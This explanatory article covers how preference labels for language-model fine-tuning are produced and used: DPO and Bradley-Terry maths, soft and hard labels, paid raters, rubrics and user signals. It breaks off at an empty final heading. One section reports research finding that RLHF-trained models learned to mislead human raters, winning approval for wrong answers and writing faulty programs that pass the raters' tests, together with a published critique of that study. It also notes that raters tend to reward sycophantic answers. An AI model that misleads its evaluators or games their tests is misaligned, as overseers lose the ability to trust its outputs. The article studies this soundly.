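# Where preference labels for fine-tuning come from: human raters, automated judges, and the cost of soft and hard labels

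## What is a preference label, and what makes it hard or soft?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these labels late in training. By then a model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and usually to imitate example answers too. Developers then use preference labels to train it towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone, the right amount of detail and sensible refusals. They call this adjustment of an already trained model fine-tuning.

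The usual reason for asking people to compare answers, rather than write or score them, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The method is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per choice, and in some tasks they found comparing clips easier than scoring them.

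### One pair, from prompt to training

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement among raters in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. In one pair from MultiPref, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response A says in 53 words that it depends on the person's taste. Response B takes 356 words and lists factors to weigh.

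Pairs like this usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield two different answers. A labeller reads both and picks one. If the labeller picks A, the dataset records the prompt with A as the "chosen" response and B as the "rejected" one. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred A to B. Both responses may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

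Developers can use preference labels in two ways. In the older method, they train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training adjusts it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model supplies the labels. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a report from Apple, describes a similar pipeline, with a reward model trained on preferences over text and images. That pipeline doesn't use the reward model for maths prompts, because a rule can check the answer.

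Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the shorter route because it trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, describes using DPO on more than 200,000 pairs covering general conversation, Arabic, maths and instruction following.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Both routes need a bridge between a score, which is a number, and a choice, which is one response or the other. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

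$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of response A to that prompt, and $P(A \succ B \mid x)$ is the probability that a labeller picks A over B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.85 for A gives about 70%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The formula doesn't account for the mistakes people sometimes make even when one response is clearly better, so they also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

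To train a reward model, the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.36 when the chosen response scores 0.85 higher than the rejected one, and 0.05 when it scores 3 higher.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward model and still aim at the same goal. Their argument starts from the reinforcement learning stage, which maximises the score minus a penalty for drift from a reference model. That problem has an exact solution: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Now solve the same equation for the score. It equals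 $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes the response than the reference model does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That extra term is a sum over every possible response and is very expensive even to estimate. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the term cancels. What is left is the DPO loss for one pair:

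$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta g_w - \beta g_l), \qquad g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $g_w$ is how much training has raised the log probability of the chosen response, and $g_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the whole response $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began.

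We can calculate the loss for the necklace pair using invented numbers and $\beta = 0.1$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is very negative for long responses. Suppose the reference model gives the short response A a log-probability of −45 and the long response B −280. After some training, the figures are −42 and −281, so A has gained 3 and B has lost 1. The bracket is therefore $0.1 \times (3 - (-1)) = 0.4$, $\sigma(0.4)$ is 0.599, and the loss is $-\log 0.599 = 0.513$. Before training, both changes were zero and the loss was $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If the labeller had picked B, the trained model's loss would be 0.913.

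The next update raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B. The size of this update depends on $\sigma$ of the bracket with its sign reversed, which is 0.401 here, so pairs the model ranks wrongly change it more than pairs it ranks correctly. The loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B widens but never reaches zero, and a bare choice doesn't show when the gap is wide enough.

### Hard labels and three kinds of soft label

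A hard label records only which response the labeller chose, A or B (1 or 0), and not how strong the preference was. Training on hard labels gives each one what *RE-PO* (2025) calls "equal and absolute confidence", whether the labeller found the choice obvious or could barely decide.

A soft label is a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how probable or how strong a preference is. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true probability that one response is preferred to the other, for example a 70% chance that A is better. Christiano and colleagues had earlier stored each judgement as a pair of weights, with all the weight on the chosen clip or half on each for a tie, and discarded pairs the rater could not compare. Their loss function could handle any split of the weights. Several later variants of DPO also take soft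 labels.

People use the term for at least three quantities. Suppose the necklace pair has a label of 0.7 in favour of the short response.

A soft label may be a vote share, such as 70% when seven of ten raters prefer the shorter of two responses. The three who prefer the longer one are not necessarily mistaken, so adding raters would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the disagreement. With ten raters, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. The MultiPref dataset has only four raters per pair, so without ties its shares are multiples of 25%. Disagreement of this kind is common. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed on the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Most of the disagreement came from factors such as length, complexity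 and vague prompts.

It may instead be the confidence of an automated judge, a language model that compares the two responses in place of a person. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed a judge both responses, took the log-probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, and converted them into two probabilities that sum to one. A result of 0.7 on the necklace pair would involve no voters, and the judge could give it whether ten people all picked the short response or split evenly. Such a number can mix real disagreement among people with the judge's lack of information about what they think. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two. Labels from people can reduce the lack of information but not the disagreement.

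Asking a judge to state its confidence in words or figures does not solve this problem. In one of Lail's experiments, a judge predicted the rolls of weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 with no information about a die and 0.4 with a weak hint, though its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases. Token probabilities are a different measurement, but they are not a direct record of the judge's opinion either. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reported that when a judge reasoned step by step before choosing, forcing its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60% gave better results, so a label of 0.6 from that procedure could stand for near certainty.

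Running one judge ten times and counting its verdicts measures the randomness of a single model. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were 86% consistent with themselves across repeated trials at a sampling temperature of 1.0 (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), while agreement between different judges was 76%. If one judge chose the short response in seven runs out of ten, that would not mean that another judge would choose it, or that seven people in ten would.

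The third possibility is preference strength. Suppose all ten raters pick the short response, but each calls it only slightly better. Labelling forms often ask raters how much better their chosen response is. Lambert describes five-point scales running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and eight-point scales with no tie option. Somebody then has to choose how to convert these words into numbers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that sets "significantly better" to 0.95, "better" to 0.85, "slightly better" to 0.75 and "negligibly better" to 0.65. The paper calls such assignments arbitrary, which is fair, since no fact settles whether "slightly better" should be 0.75 or 0.7. With either value, the ten raters' soft label is well below 1, even though their vote share is exactly 1.

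Vote share can also be a poor measure of preference strength when nearly all raters agree. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two hypothetical pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in each pair, so both vote shares are close to 1, and Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements the same size.

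The meaning of 0.7 affects how the developer should handle the necklace pair. If it is a vote share, the developer has two groups of users to consider, and may want the model to ask how much detail the person would like. If it is a judge's confidence, paying for a few human opinions could settle which answer is better. If it is a mild preference that everyone shares, the short answer is slightly better. A dataset that stores only "0.7" lacks the information needed to tell these cases apart.

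### From soft to hard, and not back

A soft label can be made hard by picking a threshold, normally 0.5, and recording only which side of it the number falls on. Labels of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all become "A". Lee and colleagues did this to check their judge against human choices, turning [0.6, 0.4] into [1, 0]. Developers also do it before training. Lambert notes that in some early work with the eight-point scale, the reward model received only a binary signal, and the degrees of preference that raters had supplied went unused.

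A hard label can't be converted back into a soft one, because it doesn't contain the vote share. A single "A" is compatible with a true vote share for A of 0.51 or 0.99, or even 0.3, since three raters in ten would still pick A. Asking more people would reveal the share, but Whitfill and Slocum observe that real preference datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses.

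A reward model trained on hard labels can still output probabilities, because it pools thousands of pairs. If raters pick the shorter answer in 70% of similar cases, the model may learn to predict 0.7 for the next one. But that figure is an inference that depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption and on which pairs the model treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted a winner about as decisively on pairs that divided raters as on pairs that united them, even when the training data included every rater's individual label and not just the majority's. The strength of a preference is even harder to recover, because no number of choices between the two medical answers, or between the two spellings, would show that one error matters more than the other.

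### Where labels come from

Labels have three main sources. Paid raters follow written instructions and often work through companies that specialise in supplying such data. Users leave labels by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by picking one of two answers that a chatbot shows side by side. Language models serve as automated judges and have taken over much of the work since about the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lambert reports that in academic studies model-made preference data performs about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

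These sources differ greatly in price, but a cheap label can still measure the wrong thing. Every label is meant to represent a target, which may be the preferences of a product's users, those of a wider population, or a developer's written rules. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority verdicts of experts and crowd workers on part of MultiPref and found that they chose opposite winners in 9.2% of comparisons. A developer who wants the experts' judgement but buys the crowd's will train on the wrong winner in those cases. Hiring more crowd workers, or recording their votes as shares, would only measure the crowd's preferences more precisely.

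## How do paid raters produce preference labels, and where do they go wrong?

A developer who wants preference labels from people usually hires a supplier to find and manage the raters. The developer writes the guidelines, chooses the form of the raters' answers and decides which labels to keep, and each of these decisions changes what a label means.

### From recruitment to a finished label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public dataset of about 40,000 labelled pairs. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Translated, provided more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in any other language they rated. For HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the series, recruits took a training course and did trial assignments, and only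 those who passed joined the project.

Each task shows a conversation and two possible replies from different models. The rater first checks whether the task is usable, and flags it if, for instance, it contains personal data, asks for medical or legal advice, or depends on events after July 2024. Then the rater scores each reply separately from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Finally, the rater compares the replies by picking one of six grades, from reply 1 being "much better" to reply 2 being "much better", and gives a reason in a sentence or two. The scale has no grade for a tie, but raters can choose "neither response is valid". Raters may search the web but may not use a chatbot.

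The guidelines also ask raters to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to use length and difficulty of language only to break ties. In an example about the 2024 European football championship, a reply with the right winner but the wrong date and city beats one with the right date and city but the wrong winner, even though the first reply has more mistakes. If two replies seem equally good, the rater should mark the shorter one as slightly better. A rater who saw no difference in quality between the two necklace answers would therefore pick the 53-word one, and that label would reflect NVIDIA's rule about length more than the rater's taste.

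In NVIDIA's procedure, three to five raters judge each pair of replies independently. Suppose five of them give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, where negative numbers favour reply 1. NVIDIA keeps the three ratings closest to each other (−2, −2 and −1), averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives −2. This label clearly favours reply 1, although two of the five raters preferred reply 2, one of them strongly. NVIDIA drops a pair if its three closest ratings differ by more than two points, or if any rater found neither reply valid. Pairs that average to zero stay in the public dataset, but NVIDIA didn't train its reward models on them. The procedure removes careless ratings, but it also removes most evidence of a minority who may have had different preferences.

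Suppliers check the raters as well as the ratings. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes the previous dataset in the series, at least two people reviewed every rating, and the supplier removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. This excludes people who click at random, but it would also exclude a rater who often noticed errors the others missed.

All of this assumes trained raters with enough time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report from the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 American data workers, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks had estimated times, more than half felt the estimates were often too short for accurate work. The survey comes from a trade union and covers many kinds of data work, so the figures may not hold for preference labelling.

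### Choices, grades and rankings

Many developers ask raters how much better the chosen reply is, but they don't always use the answer. For Meta's open model Llama 3, raters held conversations with models and compared two replies at each turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists four grades for the chosen reply: significantly better, better, slightly better and marginally better. Meta trained on pairs with the top two grades and discarded the rest. For Llama 2, the previous version, Meta had added a margin to the loss, a term that requires a bigger gap between the two replies' scores when raters report a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

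Discarding near-ties wastes more data as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. The share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over those weeks, because the newer models gave them two good answers.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, object that Llama 3's procedure discards information that raters spent extra time supplying. They would keep every grade and define it numerically in the guidelines, so that "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer that reply. This would end arbitrary conversions from words to numbers, but raters would have to guess how other people would vote rather than report their own preference. A rater who mildly preferred the short necklace answer, but expected everyone else to prefer it too, could no longer call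 it "slightly better".

Grades also vary with the company that supplies the raters. In NVIDIA's data, ratings from Scale AI cluster around "better" for one reply or the other, while those from Translated, which handled the multilingual pairs, cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and left less difference between the replies. If the first explanation is right, a developer who uses one fixed table to turn grades into soft labels will mistake the effect of rater training for a difference in quality between replies.

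Raters can also rank several answers at once. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four answers yields six pairs. These pairs are not independent, since one misjudged answer affects every pair that includes it. Llama 3's raters sometimes produced a three-reply ranking by improving the reply they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by prompting the model to revise it. The dataset ranked the edited reply first, the chosen reply second, and the rejected reply third.

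### Comparisons against rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth some points, that a rater applies to one answer at a time. Subtracting one answer's score from another's gives a preference, and the points for each criterion show which ones made the difference. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters rank answers as well with rubrics as by comparing them directly. They recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks, such as summarising a contract's restrictions for a client, came from the legal AI company Harvey, whose experts had already written a rubric for each. The rubrics award points for particular content and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

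There is no agreed measure of how good a legal memo is, so the researchers created their own. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write answers at three levels, with instructions that set six qualities, including depth, precision and willingness to take a position, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either compared the three in pairs or scored each with the rubric. The researchers judged each method by how well it put the three levels in the intended order.

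Comparisons recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, with a median time of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for a rubric score. A developer who only needs to label a pair saves even more time, because one comparison replaces two rubric scores.

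The figure of 0.908 overstates how reliable an individual lawyer is, though. A single comparison favoured the higher-level answer 67% of the time, while a pair of rubric scores did so 54% of the time. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang points out that raters who are right only 51% of the time would produce a rank correlation near 1 if there were enough of them. The study collected an average of 17 judgements for each pair of levels on each task. If every lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. When each pair gets only one label, as is usual, the 67% figure is more relevant.

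Length is a bigger problem. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer could have done very well by always picking the longer answer. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons, with the "excellent" answer unchanged and the other rewritten by Claude to be longer. The lawyers chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for $(70.3 - 43.7)/2 = 13.3$ of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about two-thirds. On that assumption, the lawyers would pick the "excellent" answer 57% of the time if length were balanced. Some of this effect may reflect good judgement, because a longer memo can contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have improved the weaker answers. The lawyers who used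 rubrics weren't retested this way, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the two methods would remain if length were balanced.

The way the levels were made also favours judging by overall impression, because all six qualities rose and fell together. A real memo may be thorough but confusing, and its reader has to decide which matters more. Scoring by rubric might also have worked better with better rubrics. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often allotted points to things that all three answers contained or all three lacked.

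Pairwise comparisons may rank answers better than rubrics do, but they don't record the rater's reasons. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, calls pairwise comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics for ranking alone. It notes that a preference by itself provides no feedback and no grade that is independent of the other answers. One possible compromise is to have raters compare two answers and give a reason for each criterion, but nobody has tested this on legal answers.

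### How often do raters agree?

When Anthropic collected comparisons for its 2022 work on helpful assistants, crowd workers and Anthropic researchers agreed on which reply was better about 63% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, 63% agreement would mean that each picked the better reply about three times in four.

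Later studies often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If raters choose between two replies and pick the first and second equally often, 63% agreement is a kappa of 0.26. For graded ratings, researchers use a weighted kappa that counts a two-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. Zhang and colleagues calculated weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In *TaP* (2025), people who labelled the same 300 pairs agreed almost 80% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.6 if their choices were also evenly split. The lawyers in the rubric experiment agreed with the majority of their colleagues in 66.2% of comparisons, though they usually saw different versions of the answers.

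NVIDIA's newer dataset has a high weighted kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after discarding outlying ratings and the pairs that raters disagreed on most. This kind of filtering raises agreement whether or not the raters are any good. If five raters choose between two replies, at least three must agree, so keeping the three closest ratings would produce perfect agreement even if all five chose at random. A six-point scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The high kappa shows that the remaining ratings are consistent, but it is little evidence of how often two of the original raters would have agreed.

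Unfiltered agreement has not clearly improved since 2022. Raters may still have become better, because the replies they compare are now harder to tell apart, which would tend to lower agreement.

### Errors that raters share

Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong if they make the same errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite research from 2023 showing that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive (Hosking and colleagues) or are sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear (Sharma and colleagues). They then tested whether training a model on human approval makes such errors more common.

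In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a small model (Llama 2 7B) to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The raters were 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, who had three minutes and a copy of the passage to judge each answer. After the reinforcement learning, they approved more of the answers, but the model's accuracy hardly improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In a similar experiment on programming, the share of wrong programs that raters accepted rose by 18 percentage points. These raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

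Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the setup left the model little chance to succeed honestly. The software cut the passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model saw no passage at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When they supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Still, the original figures are poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

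Raters already accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers in that comparison before reinforcement learning began, and the critique applies less to that result. They had only three minutes to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether style still sways raters. In its guidelines for an earlier dataset, NVIDIA told raters to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) checked the result by using a language model to classify their written reasons. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors such as similarity to the prompt. This is weak evidence that the guidance worked, because raters who know they should judge substance will give reasons about substance, and someone won over by a confident tone may not realize it.

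*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers judged answers to scientific questions. With other features held constant, an answer that drew on a wider spread of sources than its rival (by one standard deviation) was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while an answer with more citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Length had no significant effect, so the effect of length seen among the lawyers does not hold for all experts. These raters could open the cited sources, which may have given them a better basis for judging.

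### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater paid to give a human opinion may pass the task to a language model. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers, and 44 had noticed workers using language models. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work. Some researchers had warned workers not to use a model or had disabled copying and pasting, but a determined worker can get around both measures.

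Raters who rely on an AI model are harder to detect when they choose preference labels than when they write text, because a click on "A" has no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check raters' labels for information that a model could not have supplied. The developer first has a model label the same pairs of responses, then groups the pairs by the model's label. Within each group, the method takes the rate at which a rater agrees with another rater on the same pair and subtracts the rate at which their answers match on different pairs.

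Suppose the model picked reply 1 for all 100 pairs in a group, and honest raters pick reply 1 for 70 of them. A rater who copies the model always picks reply 1, so they match an honest rater 70% of the time whether the two answers concern the same pair or different pairs, and their score is zero. Two honest raters might agree 80% of the time on the same pair but only 58% of the time on different pairs ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), for a score of $0.80 - 0.58 = 0.22$.

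In tests with simulated cheats, the method was the most robust of those compared. It works best when the developer's model resembles the one the cheat uses. It targets raters who copy or guess on some of their tasks, but catching those who blend the model's answer with their own opinion may still require pairs with known answers. Neither this study nor the survey measured how many preference labels come from chatbots.

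### How far training, expertise and tools help

Many of these errors come from raters who lacked time, knowledge or a way to check answers, so better conditions should reduce them. There is good evidence that better conditions improve consistency. In *HelpSteer2*, agreement on helpfulness started low and reached a kappa of 0.706 after reviews and the removal of unreliable raters, though part of the rise came from keeping only the three closest ratings. Specialists can also catch errors that a general rater cannot detect. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, despite having the strongest models.

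Tools help when raters have time to use them well. The programming raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They still misjudged 31.3% of programs before reinforcement learning and 45.7% after it. Some developers now also let raters consult a language model. NVIDIA forbids this, but the guidelines for human raters behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, include instructions on using language models and web search. This may make labels more accurate on factual questions, but it makes labels on questions of taste less clearly human.

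Experience alone doesn't make raters reliable. The lawyers who switched to the longer answers had been chosen for their expertise and could spend up to 20 minutes on each comparison.

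## Can users' own behaviour replace paid ratings?

A chatbot's users judge answers to their own questions, whereas the lawyers in the rubric experiment judged answers to tasks set by someone else. Users' reactions give a developer evidence of their opinions at almost no labelling cost. But users are untrained, and the developer can't make them read an answer before they react to it. The developer also has to work out what their reactions mean.

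### What a click shows

| Signal | What the product records | What the developer has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | One user's verdict on one answer | The reason for it, and what the users who didn't vote thought |
| Choice between two displayed answers | Which answer the user clicked | That the user read both and wasn't just clicking to move on |
| Regeneration | A request for another answer to the same prompt | That the first answer was poor, since some users only want a second option |
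| Edit | The text before and after the user changed it | That the change corrected a fault and wasn't a new idea |
| Accepted code | Whether the user accepted a suggestion, and perhaps whether the code is still there later | That the code was good, and not merely good enough to keep |
| Continued use | Whether the user came back | Which answer, if any, brought them back |
| Forum votes | Upvotes and downvotes on each comment | That voters read both comments and voted on quality |

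Only some of these signals yield preference pairs. A choice between two answers does, and so does an edit if the developer treats the user's version as better than the original. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses can't use it directly. Developers can instead train a model to predict the reaction, or use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from unpaired answers labelled good or bad.

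Most users don't react at all, and their silence is hard to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if it satisfied them and they were inclined to act on it. Suppose factual answers and casual chat replies each satisfy 80% of users, but half of the satisfied users copy a factual answer and only 5% copy a chat reply. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%. A developer who counted every uncopied reply as a failure would conclude that chat replies succeeded a tenth as often as factual answers, although 79% of the uncopied chat replies had satisfied the user.

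Their method estimates satisfaction and the inclination to act separately, then gives each uncopied answer a soft label, the probability that it satisfied the user. The result is unbiased if those probabilities are right. But the copy rate alone isn't enough to estimate them, since a 4% rate could come from 5% satisfaction and an 80% inclination to copy, or from 80% satisfaction and a 5% inclination. The experiments also simulated copies from existing ratings, so they don't show how well the method works on real logs.

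Some users say what they think of an answer in their next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

### Reddit votes as preference pairs

The *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)* (Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains 385,000 preference pairs derived from votes on the discussion site Reddit. Each pair consists of a question and two comments people wrote in reply, taken from one of 18 forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and law. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

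The higher-scoring comment isn't always the one readers prefer, because early comments have more time to collect votes. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. In one example, a user asks how to separate raspberries into individual seeds. One comment suggests an enzyme, and another remarks that raspberry stains fade. Suppose the stain comment appeared at nine o'clock and scored 40, while the enzyme comment appeared at noon and scored 60. The enzyme comment becomes the preferred response because it won despite its late start. If the scores were reversed, the dataset would leave the pair out, since three extra hours on display could explain the lead. (One numbered rule on the dataset's page has the timing backwards, but the introduction and the data fields confirm this version.)

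Further filters require a score of at least 10 for the question and 2 for each comment, and exclude edited questions and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. The dataset takes at most 50 comments from any one question, so that a few popular threads don't dominate.

The timing rule deals with one source of bias, but scores still reflect more than quality. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a high score attracts more upvotes. A later comment may also have arrived at a busier hour. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western and English-speaking countries, and they don't always vote for the more factual answer. Voters didn't have to compare the two comments, or even read both. A model trained on all 18 forums still predicted the preferred comment in 72–73% of test pairs, though the dataset's creators warn that a model trained on one forum will do poorly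 on an unrelated one.

A score also cannot serve as a vote share. A comment with 59 upvotes and no downvotes scores 60, and so does one with 100 upvotes and 41 downvotes. The ratio of two scores is still a rough guide to how reliable a label is. On the cooking forum, one model was trained only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs per question. It was more accurate on most test pairs than a model trained on all the pairs.

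### Estimating how careful a user is

When ChatGPT shows two answers side by side, some users read both and others click at random. A supplier of paid raters can test for this with questions whose answers it knows, but a chatbot can't choose what its users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one known to be better than the other. Careful users should then pick the stronger model's answer more often than careless ones. The formula is

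$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often careful people prefer the stronger model's answer, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin-tosser to 1 for a fully careful user. If $\mu$ is 0.8, a fully careful user picks the stronger model 80% of the time, a user with $\eta = 0.5$ does so 65% of the time, and a coin-tosser 50%. Over 50 comparisons that is about 40, 33 and 25 picks.

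Chance can move any one user's count by several picks, so the method pools data from all users with a procedure called expectation-maximization. It starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across the population and uses each user's picks to work out how likely each level of attentiveness is for that user. It then revises the guess to fit those results and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

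The developer also needs to know $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time would be fully careful if $\mu$ is 0.6, but mostly careless ($\eta = 0.2$) if $\mu$ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$, so the method still needs some expert labels.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, who labelled about 20,000 pairs. A user's attentiveness was the probability that they labelled a pair by choosing the answer an existing reward model scored higher, rather than by choosing at random. The estimates of attentiveness could be used to weight each user's labels, but the experiments used them as a filter, keeping the 80% of users with the highest estimates. Cai and Li then trained models with DPO and measured how often each one beat its starting version. In eight set-ups, filtering raised this win rate by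 1 to 8 percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without the filter, while perfect knowledge of each user's attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

The same reward model simulated the users and judged the results, so the experiments show only that the filter can recover that model's preferences from noisy labels. Real users' tastes can differ from the model's. If the stronger model wrote the 356-word necklace answer, a user who read both answers and preferred the short one would look careless. A developer who filtered out many such users would lose evidence that people want shorter answers.

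### Products that train on reactions

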